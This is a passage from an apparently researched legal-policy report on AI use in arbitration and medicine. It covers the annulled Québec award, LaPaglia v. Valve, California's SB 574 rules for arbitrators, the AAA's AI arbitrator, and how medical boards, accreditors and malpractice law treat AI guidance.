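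The court annulled the award on April 22, 2026, although Québec law bars judges from reviewing an award's merits and protects even one that is "surprising, or even legally tenuous". Schafler, Howie and colleagues (2026) report in *Superior Court of Québec* that the judge found a serious breach of the agreed procedure. According to A&O Shearman, the court reasoned that delegating the decision to AI defeated the parties' choice of arbitrator. According to Arbitration Matters' *Québec*, the problem was the reliance on invented authorities, and using AI was not in itself a ground for annulment. No state court seems to have annulled an AI-written award before, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*.

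The Québec ruling may not apply to the packaging case, where a lawyer would have misled the tribunal and the arbitrators would not have delegated anything. A court might treat their failure to check as an ordinary legal error. The buyer would have a better argument if the arbitrators had asked a chatbot to analyse the brief and copied its answer.

The award could also be at risk if arbitrators breach an AI procedure that the parties agreed on. Maurer (2026), in *AI = Arbitrators' Intelligence*, warns that a court could set aside or refuse to enforce an award if arbitrators use AI for decision-relevant tasks without every party's explicit consent. This position goes further than the Québec decision, but the argument would be strong if the parties had signed Ciarb's template agreement, which requires arbitrators to disclose AI use in advance. It would be weaker under the short order, because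 the tribunal wrote that order itself and mere guidance is hard to breach. Strict AI terms therefore protect the parties during the arbitration but give the loser more ways to challenge the award afterwards.

### *LaPaglia v. Valve*

In April 2025 John LaPaglia, an American consumer, asked a court to throw out an arbitration award that he alleged AI had written. He had claimed that Valve, which runs the Steam store for computer games, used a monopoly to overcharge him. An AAA arbitrator heard his case together with those of 22 other people and ruled for Valve. In *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, LaPaglia's lawyer, Morrow (2025), argued that the arbitrator had combined the claims without LaPaglia's consent, refused to admit an expert report on Valve's market share and "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI.

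The evidence of AI use was circumstantial. The hearing took ten days and produced a 2,000-page transcript, but the arbitrator issued a 29-page award 15 days after the last brief. Those 15 days included Christmas and New Year, and he was about to leave for the Galápagos. During a break, he had mentioned using ChatGPT to write an article for an aviation club. The award also contained unsourced statements that nobody had made in the arbitration, including a claim that Roblox, a children's game platform, was succeeding with horror elements. A law clerk asked ChatGPT whether a human or an AI had written the Roblox paragraph, and it answered that AI probably had.

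ChatGPT's answer is close to worthless as evidence, because chatbots cannot reliably identify AI-written text. The statements from outside the record are more serious, and they would also be improper if the arbitrator had added them from memory. Valve replied that there was no real evidence of AI use. It also told the court that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's lawyer in the arbitration over a letter full of citations that AI had fabricated. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) reports that the petition itself attributed a quotation to an 1853 case, but the words seem to come from a later annotation that a legal AI company reproduces on its website.

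On December 9, 2025, the federal judge dismissed the petition without deciding whether AI drafting can invalidate an award, because the amount in dispute did not exceed the $75,000 required for jurisdiction. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* describes the case as the first to seek a ruling on that question.

Morrow had only general contract terms to support her argument about AI. The agreement promised "a neutral arbitrator", a written decision and a statement of reasons, and she argued that these implied a human author. If the parties had used Ciarb's template agreement, she could have pointed to the arbitrator's explicit duties to disclose AI use and verify its output, but she would still have had to prove that he used it. In *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, a note on SVAMC's website, Reynolds advises arbitrators to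 disclose any AI tool that materially assists their drafting. This advice is firmer than SVAMC's own Guideline 3, which starts from the position that disclosure is unnecessary.

### Did the guidelines come too soon?

Leonardo Souza-McMurtrie of the University of Cambridge argued in a June 2025 essay on the Kluwer Arbitration Blog, *Soft Law for Anxious Minds and Imaginary Problems*, that arbitration bodies should have waited before issuing guidelines on AI. Souza-McMurtrie thinks that good soft law records what practitioners have learned, and cites as a model the International Bar Association's guidelines on arbitrators' conflicts of interest. Nineteen practitioners wrote those guidelines between 2002 and 2004, using reports from 13 countries and lists of situations that had come up in practice. By 2015, about 60% of practitioners considered them highly effective.

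The essay compares four texts, including those from the Vienna International Arbitral Centre and from the American Arbitration Association with its international division. It argues that the drafters were guessing, because they had almost no AI cases in arbitration to learn from. As a result, the texts agree on values that nobody disputes, such as human control and fairness, but disagree on what people should do.

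| Text | Disclosure by parties | Arbitrators' own use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMC | Not generally necessary | Tell the parties before relying on AI material from outside the record |
| Ciarb | The tribunal may require it | Consult the parties and refrain if they disagree |
| Vienna centre | Discuss it at the case management conference | At the arbitrator's discretion |
| AAA | Not addressed | General principles without a procedure |

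An arbitrator might therefore need consent to use a tool under one guideline but not have to tell anyone about using it under another. Souza-McMurtrie also worried that premature guidelines would impose needless duties or give a false impression that best practices existed.

*From Algorithms to Awards* sets out the Ciarb drafters' case for acting early. Morel de Westgaver points out that arbitration is confidential and has no general duty to disclose AI use, so nobody can measure how common it is. Surveys nevertheless show that people already use AI regularly, including to write orders and awards. Carlos Carvalho, another drafter, expects most adoption to happen out of sight, in law firms and at arbitrators' desks, and thinks the profession therefore needs a shared understanding of acceptable use early on.

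The essay addresses the point about secrecy by arguing that arbitrators could also hide conflicts of interest in the 1960s, and that the International Bar Association still did better by waiting for cases. But a conflict of interest often leaves a trail, such as a shared client or an earlier appointment, that a losing party can find later. AI drafting may leave no trace, so cases could accumulate slowly even if the practice becomes common.

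The essay's claim that the problems were imaginary was weakened eight weeks after it appeared, when the Québec arbitrator issued the award with the invented authorities. SVAMC's Guideline 7 already covered that mistake by prohibiting arbitrators from assuming that a source exists because an AI tool cited it. But the essay's criticism of the differences on disclosure still stands, and the judge in Québec annulled the award by applying ordinary arbitration law to a 2018 agreement that predated any AI guideline.

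The ICC has followed an approach closer to the one Souza-McMurtrie recommended. It kept AI out of its rules and, according to the law firm CMS, its task force has launched a survey of how arbitrators, lawyers and institutions use AI.

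## California arbitrators: guideline wording in a statute

From January 1, 2027, two of SVAMC's rules for arbitrators will apply to many California arbitrations, whether or not anyone has adopted them. SB 574, which also gives lawyers duties on AI, adds section 1282.1 to the Code of Civil Procedure. The section's two prohibitions closely follow SVAMC's Guidelines 6 and 7, which had been public for 20 months when the wording first appeared in the bill.

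### The two surviving rules

GovBuddy reproduces the final text of the act, which compares with the guidelines as follows.

| Subject | SVAMC, April 2024 | Section 1282.1, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What arbitrators may not hand over (Guideline 6) | "any part of their personal mandate" | "any part of their decisionmaking process" |
| To what | "any AI tool" | "any generative artificial intelligence tool" |
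| What they may not rely on (Guideline 7) | "AI-generated information outside the record" | "information generated by generative artificial intelligence outside the record" |
| Unless they first make | "appropriate disclosures to the parties beforehand" | The same words |
| And, "as far as practical", allow the parties | "to comment on it" | "to comment on its use" |

The statute's rule on outside information copies the SVAMC guideline almost verbatim, with about twenty consecutive words identical. The rule on delegation differs a little more. The SVAMC guideline prohibits arbitrators from delegating any part of their mandate, particularly the "decision-making process". The statute mentions only the decision-making process, so it is narrower, because an arbitrator's mandate also includes running the hearing and keeping the case confidential.

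The change at the end of the second rule may be accidental. SVAMC's text lets the parties comment on the information, for example by pointing out that it is wrong. The statute's phrase "its use" could limit them to commenting on whether the arbitrator should use the information, though a court probably would not read the clause so strictly.

### Evidence of borrowing

The claim that California borrowed from SVAMC is an inference from the wording. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026), the analysis of the January bill, credits Standard 10.80, which contains recommendations for judges, and the *Noland* decision on invented quotations. But *Noland* was about a lawyer's brief, and none of the points the committee lists from Standard 10.80 concerns delegating decisions or relying on material outside the record. Those sources explain the parts of the act on lawyers but not the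 part on arbitrators.

Senator Umberg, the bill's author, does not seem to have named a source for the arbitrator rules, and SVAMC does not seem to have said whether it was one. Umberg described the bill's aim to an Assembly committee, saying it would require a human to "make ultimate decisions with respect to arbitration", according to the Daily Journal's *AI ethics bill for courts moves ahead in Assembly committee* (2026). The drafters may also have found the wording second-hand, in an article or another organisation's rules.

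Puri (2026), in *AI in ADR*, reproduces the section on arbitrators in the January version of the bill. It had five more clauses than the final act. Two of the extra clauses match SVAMC's guidelines and three match Ciarb's *Guideline on the Use of AI in Arbitration* (2025), so coincidence is very unlikely.

| Clause in the January bill | Matching guideline | What the guideline has |
|---|---|---|
| AI must not replace arbitrators' "independent analysis of the facts, the law, and the evidence" | SVAMC 6 | The same words |
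| Arbitrators must not assume that sources exist if the AI tool cannot cite ones "that can be independently verified" | SVAMC 7 | The same rule in almost the same words |
| Arbitrators "shall not relinquish their decision-making powers" to generative AI | Ciarb 8.2 | "should not relinquish their decision-making powers" |
| They "shall avoid delegating any tasks" that could influence "procedural or substantive decisions" | Ciarb 8.2 | "should avoid delegating any tasks", with legal analysis and research as examples |
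| They "shall assume responsibility for all aspects of an award" | Ciarb 8.4 | The same words |

Every sentence of the January section has a close counterpart in one of the two guidelines, except the definition of generative AI, which California had already used in a 2024 statute. The bill's drafters changed Ciarb's "should" to "shall" in two places, as they had with *Noland*'s sentence on citations. They also left out Ciarb's list of examples, which made the ban on delegating tasks stricter but less clear.

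### Why the other clauses disappeared

The Assembly Appropriations Committee deleted all five clauses on August 13, 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *California lawmakers have days to decide whether to put personal citation verification into statute*. The committee does not seem to have published its reasons, but an earlier analysis suggests one. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026) noted that the bill listed its rules for arbitrators "using various synonyms for 'delegate'". On that view, the clauses on relinquishing powers, delegating tasks and independent analysis repeated the basic ban and could be removed without loss.

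This does not explain the other two deletions, because a rule against trusting unverifiable sources and a rule that arbitrators are responsible for their awards do not duplicate a rule against delegation. The legislature may have thought that another new clause covered them. At the Assembly Judiciary Committee's request, Umberg had agreed to clarify that using AI does not excuse arbitrators from being competent and unbiased. The final version is weaker, because it provides only that nothing in the section removes an arbitrator's existing duties of neutrality, competence and diligence, and adds no duty to check anything.

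Lobbying is the other possible explanation. The Senate committee knew of no opponents in January, but by July the American Arbitration Association (AAA) had registered as "oppose unless amended". In its letter, the AAA cited its own AI standards and asked for "thoughtful calibration" so that the bill would not impede innovation. The part the Assembly committee quotes does not name any clause. But the AAA had an obvious reason to dislike the ban on delegating tasks that could influence a decision, because it had just launched a product that drafts awards.

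The cuts removed everything that came from Ciarb and left two sentences from SVAMC. The cuts probably matter least for invented authorities, since a fictitious case is AI-generated information from outside the record. Under section 1282.1, the Québec arbitrator whose award cited such cases would have had to tell the parties first, which would have given them a chance to look the cases up. But arbitrators have no statutory duty to verify AI output, as California lawyers now do.

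### What changed when the guidelines became law

SVAMC's guidelines cover AI in general, while section 1282.1 covers only systems that generate content such as text, images or audio. A statistical program that only scores how likely each side is to win, based on past cases, may not be generative AI. If it isn't, an arbitrator who simply adopted its prediction would not break the new rule. The parties could still object that they had chosen a person to decide.

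Several neighbouring sections of California's arbitration act don't apply if the parties agree otherwise, but section 1282.1 has no such exception. Two companies that are willing to let an AI system make part of the decision therefore cannot opt out, at least under state law. However, for international commercial arbitration, section 1297.17 of the same code replaces sections 1280 to 1284.2 with separate rules, so the new section probably doesn't apply to the cross-border disputes that many of the guidelines' drafters work on.

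SB 574 sets no penalty for arbitrators. The State Bar sanctions that Bloomberg Law described could apply only to arbitrators who are also California lawyers, not, for example, to an engineer who decides building disputes. The act does change the complaints procedure in the State Bar's certification programme for arbitration providers. Certified providers must make their arbitrators follow the Judicial Council's ethics standards, and the Bar can revoke a certification. But the programme is voluntary, and the act does not add section 1282.1 to those standards.

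Suing the arbitrator is unlikely to work either. ComplexDiscovery describes an August 2026 ruling in which a federal court in Nevada dismissed a suit against a state judge who had allegedly let AI decide a case. The court held that the judge was immune and did not decide whether the allegation was true. American courts generally give arbitrators similar immunity.

The losing party's main remedy is therefore to ask a court to cancel the award. The act does not state whether a breach is a ground for cancellation. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg Government that the grounds under the Federal Arbitration Act include arbitrators exceeding their powers, misconduct and bias, but he doubted that a hallucinated citation alone would be enough. Section 1282.1 gives a losing party a better argument than LaPaglia had against Valve, because the party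 can point to a power that state law expressly denies the arbitrator.

Proving a breach will often be harder than arguing that it matters, because the disclosure rule covers only information from outside the record. An arbitrator who asks a chatbot to weigh the evidence the parties submitted may break the ban on delegation but has no duty under this section to disclose it. After the Québec ruling, Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raised the question of how to detect too much reliance on AI when an award contains no obvious mistakes.

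### The AAA's AI arbitrator

With the AAA's product there is nothing to detect, because the parties know that AI writes the first draft. The AAA began offering its AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes between two parties that are decided on documents alone. Both sides must choose to use it. A case then proceeds in these steps:

1. The parties upload their documents to the AAA's case management platform.
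2. The AI summarises and analyses the claims and the documents, and the parties can comment on the result.
3. The AI applies the law to the facts and drafts a recommended award.
4. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, edits it where necessary and signs the final award.

The tool was trained on more than 1,500 past decisions, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the Assembly committee quotes. It does not search the internet. The AAA estimates that it will shorten a small case from 60–75 days to 30–45, and expects to eventually extend the tool to consumer and employment disputes.

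Puri, a mediator and former San Francisco judge, wrote in April that SB 574 would make the tool "virtually unusable". That was a fair reading of the January bill, which banned arbitrators from delegating tasks that could influence their decisions, as a draft award almost certainly would. That clause has been removed, but ComplexDiscovery considers it an open question whether an arbitrator who approves an AI-written draft still delegates "any part" of their decision-making.

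The case for calling it delegation relies on those two words and on "process". The prohibition covers the process of deciding as well as the decision. Weighing the evidence and working out the reasons are parts of that process, and the AI does both before the arbitrator sees a draft. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard similarly argues that drafting is an integral part of reaching a decision, so having AI draft an award potentially delegates that decision. The order of work also matters, because someone who begins with a finished answer may look for reasons to keep it. Ciarb's guideline warns of "cognitive inertia" in arbitrators who rely on AI.

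On the other side, the AAA's human arbitrator can reject everything in the draft and is responsible for the award. Judges routinely sign opinions that their clerks drafted, and few people would say that the judges have delegated their decisions. Umberg's description of the bill, that a human must make the "ultimate" decision, also fits the AAA's process. The parties themselves gave the first draft to the AI, which could also mean that the arbitrator has delegated nothing, but on that reading any arbitration clause could avoid the rule.

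The deleted clauses can support either side. The AAA could argue that legislators removed the ban on delegating influential tasks because they wanted to allow that delegation. An opponent could reply that the Privacy Committee had treated the clause as another way of saying "delegate", so removing it changed nothing. Courts tend to be cautious about drawing conclusions from deleted text, and here there is no explanation for the deletion.

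Whether an arbitrator has delegated the decision to AI may depend on how carefully they review its draft. Suppose a flooring contractor claims $38,000 and the AI recommends $31,000. An arbitrator who reads only the draft, finds it sensible and signs it has delegated the decision in any ordinary sense of the word. An arbitrator who reads the contract, the invoices and the photographs, decides that one deduction was wrong and changes the figure probably has not. The final award may not show how the arbitrator reviewed the draft, so the AAA would be wise to keep a record of what its arbitrators read and changed.

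The rule on outside information raises a smaller problem. Because the tool learned from earlier awards, a draft might include an assumption about normal industry practice that neither party put forward. The arbitrator would have to disclose it before relying on it, but the parties get to comment earlier, when they see the summary of their claims.

### The Federal Arbitration Act

Even if the AAA's process counts as delegation, federal law may prevent California from prohibiting it. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes written arbitration agreements in contracts involving interstate commerce "valid, irrevocable, and enforceable", except on grounds that would invalidate any contract. Federal law overrides conflicting state law, and the Supreme Court has used the act to strike down state rules that single out arbitration or obstruct it.

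The Senate committee considered this in January and concluded that the bill "should not run afoul" of the act, because it did not affect whether claims could be arbitrated and only provided guidelines on using generative AI. This reasoning is weak, because an order that arbitrators "shall not" do something is more than a guideline, and the same analysis described the AAA's product without addressing whether the bill would prohibit it. The Daily Journal's *California tests its authority to regulate AI use in arbitration* (2026) reported that the analysis had raised questions about the rules for arbitrators but few about the rules for lawyers, whom the state clearly has power to regulate.

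Horton told Bloomberg Government that a categorical ban on AI in arbitration would risk being overridden. Under current precedent, states may not interfere with "fundamental attributes of arbitration". The phrase comes from *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that stopped companies from using arbitration clauses to rule out class actions. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, noted that the federal act tells courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms, which might include an agreement to accept an AI decision. But she thought enforcement would be questionable if no human signed the award.

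The AAA's tool would be a good test case for an opponent of section 1282.1. Both parties choose it, it makes arbitration faster and cheaper, and a human signs the award. If California prohibits it, the state is overriding a procedure the parties agreed on.

California would have a reasonable defence. Section 1282.1 leaves every agreement to arbitrate in force and lets arbitrators use AI for work that is not part of the decision, so it is not the categorical ban that Horton described. The state could also argue that a human decision-maker is a fundamental attribute of arbitration, and that the section therefore protects what the federal act was meant to promote. The federal act does not define arbitration, and Congress had no reason in 1925 to consider whether an arbitrator must be human. The section becomes easier to defend the more narrowly courts read "delegate", because a rule that only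 stops arbitrators from signing unread drafts interferes with very little.

Parties can also bring section 1282.1 into a case by choosing California law in their contract. In *Volt v. Stanford* (1989), the Supreme Court let California apply its own arbitration procedure, which had no equivalent in the federal act, because the parties had chosen California law. Courts differ on how explicit such a choice has to be. Where it is clear enough, the section could bind the parties by agreement, as the guidelines it came from do.

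## Medical regulators: licences, accreditation and malpractice

Medical boards in the United States and colleges of physicians in Canada license doctors, so they can both write guidance on AI and discipline those who ignore it, but most have presented their AI texts as advice. New Mexico's board attached penalties to its policy in August 2025, but there seem to be no publicly reported cases of a doctor disciplined under it. Hospital accreditation has so far produced only a voluntary certificate. Malpractice courts may end up giving the guidance most of its practical force.

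### How boards discipline doctors

Each American state has a medical practice act that lists the grounds for discipline, such as incompetence or unprofessional conduct. After a complaint, the state medical board's staff investigate, and the board may charge the doctor, who can contest the charge at a hearing. If the board finds the charge proven, it can reprimand or fine the doctor, or suspend or revoke the licence. Canadian regulatory colleges follow much the same steps under provincial acts, and neither they nor the state boards have to show that a patient was harmed.

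Doctors can learn from guidance how a medical board interprets a broad phrase like "unprofessional conduct", which makes it harder for them to plead ignorance later. Boards often write guidance in response to disciplinary cases. On MedBoard Matters, the North Carolina Medical Board's podcast, a speaker explained that the disciplinary committee may see a problem recur a few times, decide that doctors are confused, and ask the policy committee for a position statement. With AI, boards wrote statements before they had many cases, as the arbitration bodies did.

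### The Federation's 2024 document

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), an association of about 70 state and territorial boards, does not license or discipline anyone. In April 2024 its House of Delegates, which draws members from every board, adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. FSMB's *Public Policy Compendium* describes such policies as "intended to give guidance and encourage consistency among state medical boards". The AI policy contains principles and recommendations, not a model rule that a board could adopt unchanged.

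The document's main position is that boards regulate doctors, not tools, and that the doctor is ultimately responsible for using AI. It recommends that boards examine a doctor's conduct more closely as a tool's functions come closer to practising medicine, so a scheduling program deserves little attention and a program that proposes treatment deserves more. The drafting committee warned boards against over-regulation. It expected rules for specific applications to fall behind the technology and recommended relying on established ethical principles instead.

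The most specific passage covers how doctors should respond to an AI recommendation. If they follow it, they should be prepared to give a rationale. Simply implementing it without a rationale "may not be within the standard of care", even if the patient does well. If they depart from it, they should document why and be ready to defend the decision if the patient does badly. Their reason for departing should generally be that following the AI would not have met the standard of care.

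That last condition is too strict. Doctors often choose between two acceptable treatments, and may prefer the one the AI did not suggest even when they don't think the other would be negligent. The passage also explicitly calls for a written reason only from doctors who disagree with the AI, which gives a busy doctor a small incentive to agree. A later sentence softens this by requiring some record of how the doctor used any AI result.

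The Federation would still allow tools that are too complex for anyone to explain step by step, but expects doctors to offer a reasonable interpretation of how the tool reached its output and why following or ignoring it met the standard of care. It says doctors should also get patients' consent before using a tool in their care, disclose when and how they use AI, and check any medical records AI writes. Inadequate records were already the basis for 6% of boards' disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019.

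### New Mexico's two policies

The New Mexico Medical Board issued a one-page statement in November 2024 and replaced it with a longer policy in August 2025. The board's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2024) takes much of its wording from the Federation, which it links to, and from Oregon Medical Board's *Artificial/Augmented Intelligence* (2024), which it does not mention. Oregon described AI as ranging from a smartphone chatbot to an algorithm that suggests cancer treatments. New Mexico kept the sentence but changed the chatbot to a spam filter and cancer to heart disease.

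| Subject | Source text, April 2024 | New Mexico, November 2024 | New Mexico, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of AI | FSMB: a tool that "assists, but does not replace, clinical reasoning and discretion" | The same words | It "must not replace" reasoning and judgment |
| Knowledge of AI | Oregon: licensees "are expected to possess basic AI literacy" | The same words | Licensees "should demonstrate a basic understanding" |
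| Knowledge of the tool | FSMB: understand its design, training data and outputs | Almost the same words | Be aware of its limitations and biases |
| Acting on its advice | FSMB: accept responsibility, have a rationale and document departures | Accept responsibility | Remain legally and professionally responsible |
| Telling patients | FSMB: disclose when and how AI is used, and get consent | "Must maintain transparency" | Must inform patients of the AI's role, its limits and who makes the final decision |
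| Penalties | FSMB: boards must keep their authority to discipline | None listed | Reprimand, fine, retraining, suspension or revocation |

The revision therefore increased the threat of discipline while loosening several duties. Only the duty to inform patients became clearly more precise. Neither version includes the Federation's advice on justifying a decision to follow or override AI, which would have given the board a concrete point to check.

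The New Mexico Medical Board's revised *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Medical Practice* (2024) lists penalties, but its legal status is unclear. The board approved it as a policy, while the board's formal rules are in the state's administrative code. The policy warns that failing to understand or oversee AI properly "could constitute" unprofessional conduct under the state's medical practice act. This warning adds little to the act, which already required reasonable skill and safety. But another passage provides for discipline for violating the policy itself. American agencies usually have to propose a binding rule and take public comments before they can enforce it, so a doctor whose only offence was breaching the policy could argue that the board had never made it a rule.

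The duty to inform patients would be a likely subject for that argument. The policy covers AI in any clinical capacity, including "workflow management", and still gives a spam filter as an example of AI. Read literally, the policy might require a doctor to tell patients about the software that sorts the clinic's messages. The board keeps discretion to judge AI use case by case and presumably would not go that far.

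Doctors may have been disciplined over their use of AI even though no cases have been reported. A board can charge a doctor who signs an inaccurate AI-written note with keeping poor records, and its order need not mention the software. Boards are also only beginning to address AI. According to *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026*, a conference presentation by a Federation lawyer giving personal views, 24 of 63 boards had put AI on a meeting agenda since 2023, and most were still at the stage of "awareness".

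Texas has gone further by statute. Texas Health and Safety Code's *Artificial Intelligence in Electronic Health Record* allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they meet certain conditions. They must tell patients they are using AI and review all AI-generated records "consistent with Texas Medical Board standards", according to *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules* from the malpractice insurer TMLT. Breaches can lead to financial penalties and suspension of the licence. The legislature made the review compulsory but left the medical board to decide what a proper review involves, so a change in the board's standards could change what the statute requires.

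### Advice and standards in Canada

The College of Physicians and Surgeons of Alberta (CPSA) separates advice from standards more clearly than New Mexico's board does. Under Alberta's Health Professions Act, breaching a standard of practice is unprofessional conduct. CPSA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is one of its advice documents, which help doctors apply those standards, and carries the disclaimer that it "does not define a standard of practice". A doctor therefore cannot be guilty of unprofessional conduct for departing from the AI advice alone, and no reported case seems to involve it.

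CPSA enforces its standards. It reported that a tribunal had sanctioned a general practitioner in Grande Prairie for breaching the standard on the content of patient records, but had dismissed two other allegations. The report does not mention AI, but the same standard would apply to a doctor who let an AI scribe (a program that writes up consultations) put false details into a patient's chart. The advice on AI could then help the tribunal decide how carefully the doctor should have checked the chart.

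Other colleges use different labels, which suggest different degrees of obligation:

- **Ontario** calls its text "Advice to the Profession". CPSO's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice* (2025) replaced advice that covered only AI scribes, and according to CPSO Dialogue's *New Advice Document Supports Expanded Use of AI in Clinical Practice* (2025), it also covers tools for intake, triage and clinical decisions.
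- **Newfoundland and Labrador** has a practice guideline. CPSNL's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines such guidelines as recommendations that doctors should follow "whenever and wherever possible and appropriate".
- **British Columbia** has a professional guideline with firmer wording. Under CPSBC's *Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (2026), licensees "are expected to adhere" to its principles, and they must not move personal patient data out of the clinical environment without consent or legal authority.

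None of these is a standard of practice on AI. The colleges seem to have decided that their existing standards already cover the relevant conduct, as New York's courts decided about their rules on lawyers' signatures.

### When nobody has a licence to lose

Licensing rules bind only people who hold licences. In January 2026 Utah's AI office signed an agreement that let the company Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions, with doctors reviewing the renewals in the first phase. Utah's medical licensing board had no power to stop the programme. In April the board urged the state to suspend it, writing that people with medical backgrounds should review such proposals before programmes start, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). The state declined, according to the Federation lawyer's presentation.

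Utah's agreements waive parts of its licensing requirements for certain AI services, so the board cannot enforce the waived parts against them. By June 2026 Delaware, Kansas and Texas had also enacted programmes for testing healthcare AI under relaxed rules, and seven more states were considering bills. Washington State's medical commission was drafting a policy affirming that only humans can hold a medical licence.

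In response to these developments, the Federation created a workgroup to draft recommendations or model guidelines, particularly on AI that performs clinical functions with little or no supervision by a doctor (FSMB, *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026). The workgroup is due to report to the House of Delegates in April 2027. A board that wants power over the companies themselves would probably need its legislature to change the legal definition of practising medicine. In 2024, the Federation recommended examining that definition.

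### Accreditation

Accreditation standards apply to hospitals by contract. A hospital pays an accreditor to inspect it, agrees to meet the accreditor's standards and can lose its accreditation if it does not. The best-known American accreditor is the Joint Commission, a private non-profit. Medicare, the federal programme that insures mainly older people, accepts the Joint Commission's accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets Medicare's own conditions. Hospitals can get Medicare approval in other ways, but few can manage without Medicare's money, so a new accreditation standard can be almost as hard to ignore as a regulation.

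On September 17, 2025 the Joint Commission published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit group whose members include health systems and technology companies. CHAI (2025) described it as a first instalment. The guidance, the Joint Commission (2025) explained, was needed partly because even a tool that federal regulators have approved can disrupt a hospital's established processes and cause errors. Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations* reported seven elements, which ask hospitals to do the following:

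1. Set AI policies and make qualified people responsible for choosing and overseeing tools.
2. Protect patients' privacy and tell them when AI is involved in their care.
3. Secure patient data and limit what vendors may do with it.
4. Test tools locally and keep monitoring how well they work.
5. Report AI safety problems voluntarily, without identifying patients.
6. Assess whether a tool is risky or biased for the patients the hospital treats.
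7. Train staff to use the tools and understand their limits.

The Joint Commission's guidance on AI has not become an accreditation requirement. Katten's *New Joint Commission Guidance On The Use Of Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare*, a law firm's summary, described the guidance as a high-level framework, to be followed by non-binding playbooks and a voluntary certification. The certification launched in June 2026. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*, it assesses organisations and does not validate individual AI products. MedWrench's *Joint Commission Releases Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification* (2026) reports that organisations without Joint Commission accreditation can also apply.

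*Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026) lists the subjects it covers beyond governance as data management, risk and bias, monitoring and safety evaluation, and training. The list includes most of the seven elements. Reporting of safety problems is not listed separately, but it may come under monitoring.

Hackensack Meridian Health's *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026) announced the first certificate for a health system in July. A hospital network that volunteers early probably already has most of the required structures, so the certificate may not have changed much at Hackensack Meridian. It would matter more if an insurer or a large employer required it, because hospitals would then have to meet the standards to keep that business.

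AI standards may become binding sooner in radiology. Jeffries (2026), in *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*, reported on December 2 that the American College of Radiology will assess how facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027. The College already accredits scanners, and for CT and MRI scans outside hospitals, Medicare pays for the scan itself only if an approved body has accredited the supplier. The AI programme is separate, but if the College later moved its AI standards into the accreditation that Medicare requires, imaging centres would have to follow them to be paid for those scans.

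### What a patient has to prove

Patients who sue a doctor for negligence must prove four things:

- The doctor owed them a duty of care, which normally follows from treating them.
- The doctor's conduct fell below the standard of care.
- That failure caused an injury, usually on the test that they would more likely than not have avoided it with proper care.
- They suffered harm that the law compensates.

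In most American states, the standard of care is what competent doctors in the same field would do in similar circumstances. Courts have traditionally given doctors' customs far more weight than those of other industries, which normally cannot avoid liability just by following custom. One exception is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which the Supreme Court of Washington held eye doctors liable for not giving a simple glaucoma test to a patient in her early thirties, although the profession did not routinely test people under forty.

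Patients almost always need a medical expert to tell the jury what the standard of care was. A guideline cannot replace the expert, partly because the rule against hearsay restricts the use of statements by people who are not in court to answer questions. Under the federal rules of evidence, lawyers can read a passage from a medical publication to the jury if the publication is a reliable authority and an expert witness relies on it or is questioned about it. Some states are stricter. A guideline can therefore support either side's expert, and the jury decides how much weight to give it.

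Accreditation standards can also be evidence in malpractice suits. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a college student lost a leg after hospital staff failed to act on signs that his cast had cut off the circulation. The Supreme Court of Illinois held that the jury could consider national accreditation standards, state regulations and the hospital's own bylaws. These did not settle the standard of care, but they helped show what the hospital could have done and should have known. By the same reasoning, a patient harmed by an untested AI tool could cite the Joint Commission's guidance on local testing against a hospital that never sought certification.

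### Bolam and Bolitho

English law gives the profession more control over the standard. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a psychiatric patient broke his hips during electroconvulsive therapy given without muscle relaxants or restraints. Doctors disagreed about whether those precautions were wise. The hospital won after the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors would do something else.

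The House of Lords added a limit in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A court can reject expert opinion that has no logical basis, for example because the experts never weighed the risks against the benefits. The judges expected this to be rare.

When two respectable experts disagree, an American jury can choose the one it finds more convincing and hold the doctor liable. In an English case, which a judge now decides alone, the doctor wins if the defence expert represents a responsible body of medical opinion and that opinion is logical. A guideline therefore helps an English patient less than an American one, because it shows what one group of doctors recommends, not that every responsible doctor agrees. An English doctor who followed the guideline benefits more, since compliance is good evidence that a responsible body accepts the practice. Some American states have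 a similar defence for doctors who follow a respected minority view.

Canadian courts fall somewhere between the two. In *ter Neuzen v. Korn* (1995), the Supreme Court of Canada held that following standard medical practice generally protects a doctor, unless the practice is "fraught with obvious risks" that a person without medical expertise could recognise.

### Section 6(b) of the restatement

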